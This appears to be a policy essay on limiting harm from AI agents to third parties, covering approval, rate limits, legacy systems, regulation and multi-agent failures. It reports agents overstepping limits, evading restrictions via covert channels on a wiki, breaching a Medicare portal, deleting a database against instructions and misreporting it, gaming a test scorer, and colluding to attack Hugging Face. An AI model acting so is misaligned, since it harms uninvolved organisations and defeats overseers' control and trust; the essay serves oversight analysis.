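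Researchers who use agents to search for security flaws could confirm each flaw, rank it by severity and send a tested repair with the report. They could also keep the details private until owners have had a realistic chance to install the repair. If an old system's maker has gone out of business, its owner may have to disconnect it from outside networks instead. Slowing down the search would be a poor solution because attackers wouldn't slow down too.

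### Can a person approve every action?

Requiring a person to approve every action to compensate for an agent's speed often wouldn't keep people safe. It would also, by definition, rule out AI agents, a loss a company might accept if approval did keep people safe.

The hypothetical freight port's five booking agents together send 100 requests a minute. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, the port needs 50 people checking at once. If it assigns one person, she has 0.6 seconds for each request. At the error rate assumed earlier, one harmful mistake in 20,000 requests, a mistake would reach her about every three hours. Few people could stay alert enough to catch it, and the screen would probably give her too little information to recognise it anyway.

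The port might then be worse off than with no approval, because everyone would assume that someone had checked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. It argues that an overseer must understand when to intervene and have enough control to do so. Human intervention can also introduce errors, as Knight's attempted repair did.

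Some protective systems, such as automatic emergency braking, work only because they act faster than people can. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so waiting for the driver to approve the braking could use up all the distance available. Rejecting a duplicate order before it reaches an exchange also requires acting faster than a person could.

However, the exemption for protective systems needs limits. Braking for a plastic bag can cause a crash, and the data centres in Virginia disturbed the grid when they disconnected to protect themselves. A fast protective system should act without approval only if its developers have shown that a false alarm does limited harm to other people. Even then, people should regularly review its record.

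That kind of review is one of the slower forms of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. They distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns over many tasks and retrain or redesign the system. A third layer is the enforcement of laws and contracts. An agent may act too fast for real-time oversight and still benefit from the other two. For example, a reviewer who studies 200 of yesterday's bookings is too late to prevent the mistakes in them, but she might discover that the agent misreads one customer's forms and have it corrected before tomorrow.

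### Matching the safeguard to the action

| Safeguard | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A few serious decisions that can wait | Becomes a formality at high volume |
| Rate limit | Many small actions that people can undo | Permits one disastrous action |
| Automatic monitor | Fast errors with a measurable sign | Misses errors nobody anticipated |
| Delay before acting | Irreversible actions that aren't urgent | Useless if nobody looks during the delay |

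The port could use all four. It might require a person to approve any lift over an occupied lane, and delay each move of dangerous goods by ten minutes so that the dispatcher has time to object. An automatic monitor could halt an agent that repeatedly books and cancels the same slot. A rate limit would apply to the remaining bookings.

The port can base the limit on how many wrong bookings it can correct. Suppose the clerks can correct 50 in a shift without delaying trucks, and someone can halt the agents within five minutes. The agents together may then make 10 bookings a minute. Because all five could fail at once, they share that limit, and each gets two a minute. At night, when the person on call needs half an hour to halt them, the total falls to 50 ÷ 30, or about 1.7 a minute.

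The forwarders would object to the limit because their agents now send 20 requests a minute each. But many of those requests only look up information, and the limit needn't apply to them (the booking system's capacity is a separate constraint). For the rest, an automatic monitor that stopped all five agents within five seconds of an error would allow only about eight bookings at their present combined speed, provided it detected the error. It might miss a misread hazard code, and the number of containers sent to the wrong bay would then still depend on how quickly a person responded.

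The port should therefore measure the response time in unannounced drills, including at night, rather than take it from a written procedure. Knight's staff saw their problem almost immediately and still needed most of an hour to stop it. If the forwarders want a higher limit, they can pay for a night shift that can respond faster, so that the firms that benefit from the speed bear the cost.

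## Agents on legacy software and industrial control systems

The freight port needs a way to enforce its limit of ten bookings a minute on its agents, and a booking system designed for a few clerks probably can't do this. The system's designers expected clerks to fill in forms honestly and in the usual order, to stop when the system refused a request, and to use their broad access rights sparingly. An agent can violate all of these expectations while sending only valid requests.

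### How a valid request does harm

A booking takes the port's system half a second, so it can handle 120 a minute. A search of the archive takes five seconds because the system has to read old records from disk, but clerks search it only a few times a day. Suppose each of the five agents starts looking up past prices there twice a minute. Their ten searches take 50 seconds of every minute, which leaves enough time for only 20 of the 30 bookings the clerks send. Each agent is still far below the 18 requests a minute that looked like its fair share.

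The order of requests can matter as much as their number. Suppose the system checks a container's contents against the bay only when someone assigns the bay. Clerks always enter the contents first because that field is at the top of the form. An agent might reserve the bay first, because bays are scarce, and add the contents a minute later. The system would then check the bay against a blank field and accept the booking, even if the container holds chemicals and the bay is for food.

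Suppose a port's booking system lets clerks cancel any firm's container booking, so that they can cover for one another at lunch. A clerk would telephone before cancelling another firm's booking, but an agent with a clerk's account might cancel it to free an earlier slot for its own customer, leaving the other firm's driver waiting in the yard. Old systems often have only one or two kinds of account, so the port may have no simple way to give an agent fewer rights than a clerk.

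The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, describes a company that lets an agent change files on all its devices so the agent can install updates. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks the agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A human administrator would probably have asked why the employee wanted the logs deleted.

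### Crawlers on sites built for readers

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has measured what happens when software reads a site designed for people. According to its *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, the foundation has two main data centres and five caching centres, which keep copies of recently requested pages. This works well for people, who mostly want the same pages at the same time. Crawlers visit every page, including ones that few people read, so the main data centres often have to supply pages that the caching centres don't have.

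Bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, according to a Wikimedia post quoted in jsr6720's *Robots all the way down*. If both figures describe the same traffic, a bot's page view is roughly three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's. Wikimedia's engineers constantly have to block crawlers to keep them from slowing the site for readers.

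The bandwidth Wikimedia uses for images and other media rose by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025. The Signpost (2025) attributes the rise largely to programs that copy images for AI models. The increase leaves less spare capacity for major news events, when demand is high and readers could notice the effect.

Most of these crawlers do one fixed job and hardly count as agents. But an agent researching a question also opens pages that few people read, so it puts a similar load on the site.

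Smaller organisations have fewer ways to cope with bot traffic. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, found that bots had disrupted many, but not all, online cultural collections. The bots tended to arrive in bursts, and the people running most collections noticed them only once their sites had problems. Their visitor statistics weren't designed to count bots, so more collections may have been affected than recorded.

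Open-source software projects have had the same trouble. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for many of them, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024, costing it more than $5,000 in bandwidth. When Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, traffic for the affected files fell by about three-quarters.

Blocking works only on crawlers that a site can recognise, so some open-source projects have installed Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before a page loads. The puzzle takes one reader a moment, but the time adds up for a company that fetches millions of pages. Readers with old phones may wait longer, and those whose browsers don't run scripts may not get in at all. Wikimedia offers complete copies of its text for download, which is better for everyone when crawler operators use them.

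### Who cleaned up after the agents

Agents that can write to a site can cause more work than agents that only read it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits in May and June 2026 to DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers. The agents used its pages to exchange messages, including advice on how to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

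A wiki can let anyone edit because mistakes and vandalism usually appear slowly enough for other users to undo them. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that the agents created backup pages when one of DseWiki's moderators began deleting their pages in June. At 20 seconds per edit, a moderator would need 83 hours to check and remove 15,000 edits.

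OpenAI first publicly acknowledged the "wiki incident" on 5 September, weeks after learning of it and after Reuters had reported it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

A month later, Wikimedia published its own findings. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that agents Wikimedia attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Wikimedia discovered this itself and had to deal with it.

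Sometimes the person who deployed the agent suffers the damage. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of software investor Jason Lemkin's project, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin later recovered the data. Unlike DseWiki's moderator, he had chosen to use an agent and could stop using it.

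### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. The site published aggregated statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, mostly for researchers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare statistics site.

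The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government said the same in its briefing. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the impact as relatively minor.

Nobody at Services Australia, which runs the portal, noticed the breach. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and waited another 29 days before emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. If the agent had been altering statistics, researchers could have relied on false figures for almost three months.

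The burden fell mainly on people who had nothing to do with the agent. Security analysts worked overnight to check the report, other staff searched the logs, and researchers lost access to the portal. The government also had to set up a task force. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated legacy system and reports that the minister wants its data moved to a better-protected site.

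Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and said OpenAI would in future notify those affected immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing past runs.

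Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also suggested Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sound advice, because a criminal who exploited the same flaw wouldn't report it. But it would also make the owners of old systems pay for a risk that agents have increased, even though preventing this breach would have cost OpenAI less than replacing every old portal would cost governments.

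The portal's error messages would have stopped most human users. A researcher who can't open a file usually gives up or asks someone for it. An agent may treat the error as an obstacle to its task and try to get around it, so messages that were enough to restrict access for years may no longer be.

### When a command moves a pump

*Operational technology* is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as pumping water, generating power or running a production line. Many of its weaknesses resemble those of old office software, but three differences make them more dangerous.

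When a controller receives a command to open a valve, the valve opens, whereas a clerk may correct a wrong bay in the port's system before anyone acts on it. Some old control protocols can't check who sent a command. Modbus, which dates from 1979 and is still common, has no such check in its original form. Its designers assumed that anything able to send a message on the plant's network belonged there.

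Updates are rare, because a plant may have to stop production to install one and then retest everything. Controllers can stay in service for twenty years. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, says the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if the true figure is several weeks, a water plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year can't install updates fast enough.

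Availability also comes first in industrial control systems. Services Australia could take its statistics portal offline while it investigated, but a water company can't switch off a town's supply for a week. Operators may therefore have to keep a suspect system running and isolate the agent from it.

Merely querying an industrial control system can be dangerous. NIST's guide to control-system security describes how a routine scan to identify the devices on a network made an idle robotic arm nearly three metres long swing round, though nobody had sent it a command to move.

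### The 2025 guidance on control systems

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document gives owners of critical infrastructure voluntary advice on machine learning, language models and agents, organized under four principles.

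The principle of understanding AI covers how AI can fail in a plant. A model becomes less accurate as the process changes, a language model may invent a reading, and false alarms distract operators. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in control systems. Owners should agree with suppliers who is responsible for each stage of the system's life, from design to maintenance. They should also train staff to run the equipment without the AI and to check its output by other means, such as a separate gauge.

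Owners should next ask whether an established technology would do the job instead of AI. The agencies give the example of software that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It should cut downtime by 25%, raise few false alarms and never push network bandwidth use above 80%. The bandwidth limit keeps the software from crowding out older equipment on the network.

Several recommendations under the same principle concern suppliers and data. Owners should control who can see plant data and where suppliers store it. Suppliers should disclose any AI in their equipment, list its software components, and let the owner switch AI features off. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent access to the plant's systems. Owners should also test whether the AI responds fast enough, limit how much it actively controls equipment without a person involved,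 and keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control.

The principle on governance requires named people to be responsible for the AI, from the chief executive to the plant's engineers. Owners should include the AI in their normal security audits. They should try it on test equipment, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the live plant. They should also set a minimum level of performance, below which the plant reverts to control without AI. The agencies acknowledge that most AI standards were written for office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety certification a plant needs.

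The remaining principle covers oversight and failure. Owners should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, record each component's actions under its own identity, and define safe operating limits. People should take part in critical decisions. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass the AI. CISA and its partners warn that problems with AI that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice them.

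The advice covers the plant thoroughly but includes much less about people outside it. In the generator example, the list of key stakeholders includes the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment's owners, but not the customers who would lose power if the software missed a failure.

### The 2026 guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by six agencies in May 2026, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. It also advises organisations to plan for agents to behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

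Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and appear in a register, and systems should refuse any agent that isn't listed. An agent should have only the rights its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task ends. Systems should check those rights at every request, since a check made only at start-up may be out of date an hour later. The agent must not be able to extend its own rights.

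The agencies want people to approve actions that are hard to reverse or would have serious consequences if wrong, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The organisation has to decide in advance which actions these are, because an agent that decides for itself might classify a deletion as routine. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the decision to a person.

Organisations should first deploy an agent in an isolated environment, then widen its use in stages, with a way to withdraw autonomy after failures. Testers should try to make the agent misbehave, varying how much autonomy it has and whether other agents are present. Organisations should also approve the outside tools an agent may use and separate high-risk agents from other systems.

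Once an agent is in use, its operators should monitor its internal steps as well as its results, keep logs that it can't alter, and be able to restore an earlier version. Someone must also be accountable for its errors, which is difficult to arrange when several agents each contribute part of a decision.

These measures would prevent many failures, but nearly all of them protect the organisation that runs the agent. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones, but don't mention using them to keep other organisations' websites usable. Restricting agents to low-risk tasks has the same weakness. Looking up public figures on medical spending was a low-risk task for OpenAI, but it created a risk for Services Australia.

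### Five controls and their gaps

The two sets of guidance, together with the incidents, point to five controls that an old system's owner could ask for.

Narrow access rights would stop an agent from cancelling another firm's booking, but they don't help when the harm comes from something the agent is supposed to do, such as searching the archive or reserving a bay before entering the contents. They are also hard to apply to a system with only one kind of account.

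A **read-only trial** lets an agent see live data and recommend actions while people continue to do the work. The port could compare a month of recommendations with what its clerks did. But reading can overload a system, as the archive searches do, and a quiet month won't show how the agent behaves in a storm. The trial also can't show how others would react to the agent's actions, because the crane dispatcher never has to redo a sequence for a booking that was only recommended.

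A **gateway** is a program between the agent and the old system that checks each request and blocks those outside set limits. Its main advantage is that the owner doesn't have to alter the old system. It can also compensate for accounts with coarse permissions, because the agent never gets a clerk's password and its requests reach the system only if the gateway forwards them.

Suppose an agent saves a water company money by switching off a pump when electricity is expensive. The tank holds 400 cubic metres above its minimum level and the town uses 100 an hour, so the supply lasts four hours. If the agent loses its connection, a technician needs 1.5 hours to reach the pump and restart it by hand, so the gateway should alert the technician once the pump has been off for 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 hours.

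On a hot day the town might use 160 cubic metres an hour, and the tank would then reach its minimum after 2.5 hours, just as the technician was setting out. A gateway enforces only the limits that someone thought to write, so this one would have to calculate the limit from current demand. The gateway could also fail, so clerks and technicians should be able to reach the old system directly.

**Staged change** means connecting one agent or one pump, watching the results and then adding another. It catches faults in a single agent but can miss problems that appear only at scale. If the port connects its agents one by one, the first four cause no problems, but by then traffic has reached 110 of the 120 requests a minute that the system can handle, and a queue forms when the fifth is connected. The port should therefore measure the spare capacity left at each stage, since a lack of complaints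 is little evidence that the next stage will go well.

Manual operation works as a fallback only if people practise it. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios in which agents might cause harm in particular jobs. Loss of workers' skills and oversight ability made up 21.3% of them, mostly where the agent assisted a person rather than replacing one. A sample of workers found the scenarios plausible, but the percentage is a share of generated scenarios and doesn't measure how often skills actually decline.

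The port could run one shift a month without agents to keep the clerks in practice and test whether they can still manage alone. But the agents may have attracted more cargo than the clerks could handle, in which case the port also needs a plan for turning some of it away.

### What the law requires of third-party safety

The EU's AI Act classifies some AI as high-risk, including safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. An agent that controls pressure in a water main could qualify. The port's booking agents probably wouldn't, because booking cargo isn't on the list. Their mistakes can still put a load over an occupied lane.

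Providers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, keep records, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

The Act's separate duties for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already apply. LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the European Commission received OpenAI's account of the DseWiki case under the Act and opened an inquiry.

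In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative to promote voluntary standards for agents. Its earlier request for information included a question about non-users, but the question doesn't require anyone to do anything.

None of these texts contains a no-added-risk requirement for third parties. Some of their provisions come fairly close.

| Text | Binding? | Closest provision | What it lacks |
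|---|---|---|---|
| Control-system guidance, 2025 | No | Its definition of risk includes harm to "the ecosystem that includes the organization" | Any limit on that harm |
| Agent guidance, 2026 | No | Owners should understand and accept a component's "possible external effects" | The consent of those affected |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 | Remaining risk to people must be acceptable | A comparison with their risk before the AI arrived |
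| NIST's agent work | No | A question about people who aren't using the agent | A requirement |

The AI Act comes closest, because it covers risks to people whether or not they use the system. But it requires only that risks be acceptable, which allows them to increase. Suppose the Act did cover the port, and injuries to its ground crew rose from two a year to three. The port could comply by arguing that the risk was still acceptable for such work, but it would fail the group rule.

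The tests these texts recommend also mostly concern a single organisation's agents. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out in a 2025 essay that no framework required AI companies to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents, or gave them a way to do so. The port's queue appears only when several firms' agents work at once, so each firm could test its own agent thoroughly and never see the queue.

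Australia may go further on reporting. In November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a new regulator and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent such incidents. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, and the federal police said they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

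A reporting duty wouldn't by itself limit anyone's risk, but a regulator would need the reports to enforce a limit. Services Australia couldn't have counted a breach it didn't know about. For this purpose, the reports would have to go to the affected organisation as well as the government, and record the hours of work and loss of service that the incident caused there.

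## Acting in many domains at once

A duty to report incidents is easiest to follow when everyone agrees what counts as an incident and which regulator to tell. Both are usually clear after a car crash, but much less clear when one AI agent books freight, moves money, writes code and sends messages to complete a single task, because each activity has its own rules and regulator.

Suppose one of the freight port's five forwarding firms tells its agent to ship 40 containers by Friday. The agent reserves crane slots, pays the deposits, writes a short program that converts the cargo list into the port's format, and messages the truck drivers. A task like this breaks four assumptions common in sector standards.

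### What sector standards take for granted

Regulators normally write a standard for one kind of machine or transaction. The UN's driverless-car rules apply to vehicles, and the US market access rule applies to orders that brokers send to an exchange. The forwarder's agent may fall under payment rules at one step and data protection rules at the next, and no standard covers the whole task. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of four UK regulators, gives the example of a retail assistant that could raise concerns under data protection, network security, financial, online safety, competition and consumer law at the same time.

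Standards also assume a stated operational domain, such as the streets where a robotaxi may drive. A general agent can act wherever its passwords and network connection allow, and it can extend that range by writing a new program during a task. According to the DRCF, most agents in use so far handle only a few steps under close supervision. These agents have a narrow domain in practice only because their operators restrict them.

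A freight forwarder's AI agent can come under several regulators, whereas a carmaker knows which authority approves its cars. The forwarder might be in Britain, its bank in Singapore, and the supplier of its AI model in California. Each regulator can examine the part of the task within its own remit and country, but nobody is responsible for checking a payment together with the crane lift it triggers.

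The remaining assumption is that accidents can be counted. Aviation analysts can calculate a risk ratio because a near mid-air collision is the same kind of event with and without the equipment. The freight agent's mistakes might include a late delivery, a duplicate payment, a leaked address and an injured worker, with no obvious way to add them together. One organisation may also record the mistake while another records the harm.

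### Chain: from an invoice to the yard

In a *chain*, an act that is harmless in one domain causes harm in another. Suppose the forwarder's accounting software rejects long product descriptions, so the agent writes a program that cuts them to 21 characters. "Lithium-ion batteries, damaged" becomes "Lithium-ion batteries", which is good enough for an invoice. A week later, the agent uses the invoice records to fill in a port booking. The port's system assigns the container to a bay meant for undamaged batteries, and the ground crew work beside it without knowing about the fire hazard.

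An accountant would find nothing wrong with the invoice, and the port's check worked correctly on the description it received, so separate tests of the agent's accounting and its bookings could both pass. Testing how the domains affect each other takes more work, because the number of connections grows quickly as domains are added. An agent that works in 4 domains has 4 × 3 = 12 connections, and one that works in 10 has 90. The port could protect its crew with less work by accepting safety information only from the shipper's original declaration, never from records made for another purpose.

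### Correlation: many copies, one choice

*Correlation* occurs when many copies of an agent make the same choice at the same time. Suppose a storm stops the crane all morning, and the afternoon session has room for three of the five firms. Each agent claims a place with 60% probability, so on average three do.

If the agents decide independently, at least four of the five claim a place about 34% of the time. If all five run the same model on the same forecast and always decide alike, they all claim a place 60% of the time and none do the other 40%, leaving the crane idle. Average demand is the same in both cases, so a port that measured only the average would miss the difference.

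Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for the variance of total demand, a measure of how widely it swings:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Here N is the number of agents, p is the probability that each makes a request, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. For the five port agents, the variance is 1.2 if they are independent. A correlation of only 0.25 doubles it, and perfect correlation multiplies it by five. The effect grows with the number of agents, so with 101 agents a correlation of 0.01 doubles the variance.

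### Four agents and two places

Mori and Johnson also ran an experiment with language models. In each round, every agent decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource, such as energy or bandwidth. The main comparison had four agents and two units, so three or more requests caused an overload. An agent gained a point if it made a request and there was no overload, or if it held back and there was one. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents couldn't communicate, but they knew the capacity and saw the number of requests in recent rounds.

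The researchers compared the models with random access, in which each of the four agents independently has a 50% chance of making a request in each round. Of the 16 equally likely outcomes, four have three requests and one has four requests, so random access overloads the resource in 5 ÷ 16 = 31.25% of rounds.

| Who decides | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Random access | 31.25% |
| Smaller models (such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) | 53.8% |
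| Larger models (such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 72.5% |

The comparison between larger and smaller models is less certain than the rest of this result. Mori and Johnson caution that their 43 runs also differed in other ways, including the personality they told each agent to adopt, so model size may not explain the gap. Personality made a large difference in runs with three larger models and one unit, where agents told to be cautious overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and agents told to be optimistic did so in 89%. Each run had only three or four agents, and newer models might behave differently.

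It is also unclear how much of the overload came from correlation between the agents' requests. The researchers suggest that similar reasoning led the models to make requests together, but four independent agents that each made a request 74% of the time would also overload the resource in about 72.5% of rounds. In the runs with optimistic agents, the timing of requests was almost uncorrelated, and overloads occurred because every agent made a request in nearly every round.

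The scoring may also have encouraged this. If four independent players each tried to maximise their own score, they would settle on requesting about 65% of the time, since at that rate none of them could do better by changing. They would then cause an overload in about 57% of rounds, slightly more often than the smaller models did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can overload a shared resource while following their instructions, but weaker evidence that they do so because they think alike.

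Random delays help when agents act at the same time, but they do little when agents all make requests too often. Limiting those requests takes a quota or a price. The port can avoid both problems by allocating the afternoon places itself. Random delays are more useful where nobody can allocate access.

### Conflict: undoing one another's work

In a *conflict*, agents that each behave sensibly undo one another's work. Suppose the five firms share a pool of empty containers. One firm's agent moves an empty container near the gate so that a truck can collect it sooner. Another firm's agent moves it to the far end of the yard to make room for cargo. If one agent or the other moves it every five minutes, the container takes up 12 of the crane's 30 moves an hour, and the ground crew work under 12 lifts instead of one.

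Joe Vaccaro, an executive at the network equipment company Cisco, argues in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) that an agent can't reliably tell whether another agent's change was a decision or an error. Correcting an error is part of an agent's job, but reversing a decision puts the two agents in conflict. Vaccaro's main scenario is invented, and he is responsible for a Cisco product line in a related field, but the reasoning is sound. Besides giving each agent its own login, the port could require agents to give a reason for every move and to get the dispatcher's permission before reversing one that is less than an hour old.

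### The AWS outage of October 2025

A conflict of this kind disabled part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. It involved ordinary automation, not AI agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how it began with DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on.

Other computers find DynamoDB by looking up its address in a directory. One program regularly writes a new plan for the directory, and three independent copies of a second program apply the plans. Three copies run so that the service can survive if one fails.

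Late on 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had confirmed at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia, another copy had installed a much newer plan and begun deleting old ones. The slow copy replaced the new plan with its old one, which the other copy's clean-up then deleted. The deletion left the address blank and the system in a state that none of the copies could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

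The engineers restored the address in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen because the conflict had set off other failures. AWS's system for managing its servers relies on DynamoDB, and many of the servers' registrations had lapsed. When the system tried to re-register them all at once, each attempt took so long that it expired and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, delays in setting up network connections caused working equipment to fail automatic health checks, which took it out of service. People calling companies that ran their call centres on AWS heard busy tones or silence.

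AWS owned every program involved and had all the logs, but its engineers still needed 50 minutes to identify the source. If the programs had belonged to five competing firms, no firm could have seen the whole sequence without asking the other four for their records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, though the company had no part in the test.

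METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

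Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They still sought a passing score, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer but assumed the scorer would also check how they had found it. The scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

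All three mechanisms appear in this case. An exercise inside one company led, through a chain of steps, to a break-in at another. Many copies of the same model were stuck on similar tasks and looked for the same way out. They also got in each other's way, and OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that others were blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause. But communication let the agents divide the work, which correlation alone could not have done. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a sprawling hierarchy, in which the agent that had created the message board handed its work to a successor as its own computing budget ran low.

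The agents were also mistaken about who could authorise an action. One recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task and paused. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, but this didn't protect Hugging Face from the other 700.

Hugging Face had to repair the damage before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, hired outside specialists and informed the police. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. The agents had also taken control of an application run by a customer of another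 company, Modal.

Hugging Face was better equipped than most victims would be. It used AI to detect the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to run an openly available model on its own computers instead, which a small museum or water company probably couldn't have done.

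The findings are limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and lacked records of a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes any other important removal. The test ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. The case is therefore a poor guide to how often a commercial booking agent would do such a thing, but it is strong evidence that tests need to protect people outside them.

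### Five proposals

The most familiar proposal is to require separate approval in each domain, so the payments regulator approves the agent's payments, the port approves its bookings, and so on. This gives each decision to people who understand it and would catch an agent that ignores a payment limit. It would not catch the battery label fault, which lies between two domains that have each approved their own part. It also would not have helped Hugging Face, which was never one of the domains in OpenAI's test.

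A common minimum for all agents would close some of those gaps. It might require every agent that can change something outside its operator's systems to identify itself, keep a record of its actions, stop on request, and have an operator who notifies anyone it harms. UK firms told the DRCF (2026) that they want common standards across a user's whole journey, but with duties that increase with autonomy instead of a simple division into agents and everything else. A sliding scale makes sense for expensive duties such as independent testing, but less sense for keeping records or notifying victims, because a person standing under a crane has the same interest in both however autonomous the agent operating it is.

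Limits on total reach would cap how much one agent, or one operator's agents together, can affect before somebody checks. After its outage, AWS is adding such a limit on how much capacity a load balancer (a device that spreads traffic among servers) can remove when health checks fail. This works even if nobody predicted the particular fault. Such limits are harder to apply across organisations. The port's earlier limit of 50 wrong bookings was based on what its clerks could correct in a shift. If each booking also sends out a driver and pays a haulage company, 50 wrong bookings also lead to 50 misdirected trucks and 50 payments, which the port's clerks can't reverse. Only the forwarder can see the bookings, trucks and payments together, so the forwarder has to apply the limit, and the port should be able to audit it.

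Shared incident reporting would help most with harms that no single party can see in full. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (2025), Natàlia Fernández Ashman and Marta Bieńkiewicz of the Cooperative AI Foundation propose central reporting, registries and agent IDs. They compare these with the system that lets ships see one another's position and course.

A central body could match a victim's report with an operator's, but only if the operator has noticed something to report. OpenAI got its first warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, but the staff who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what the earlier sighting meant. Reports should therefore cover near misses as well as harm.

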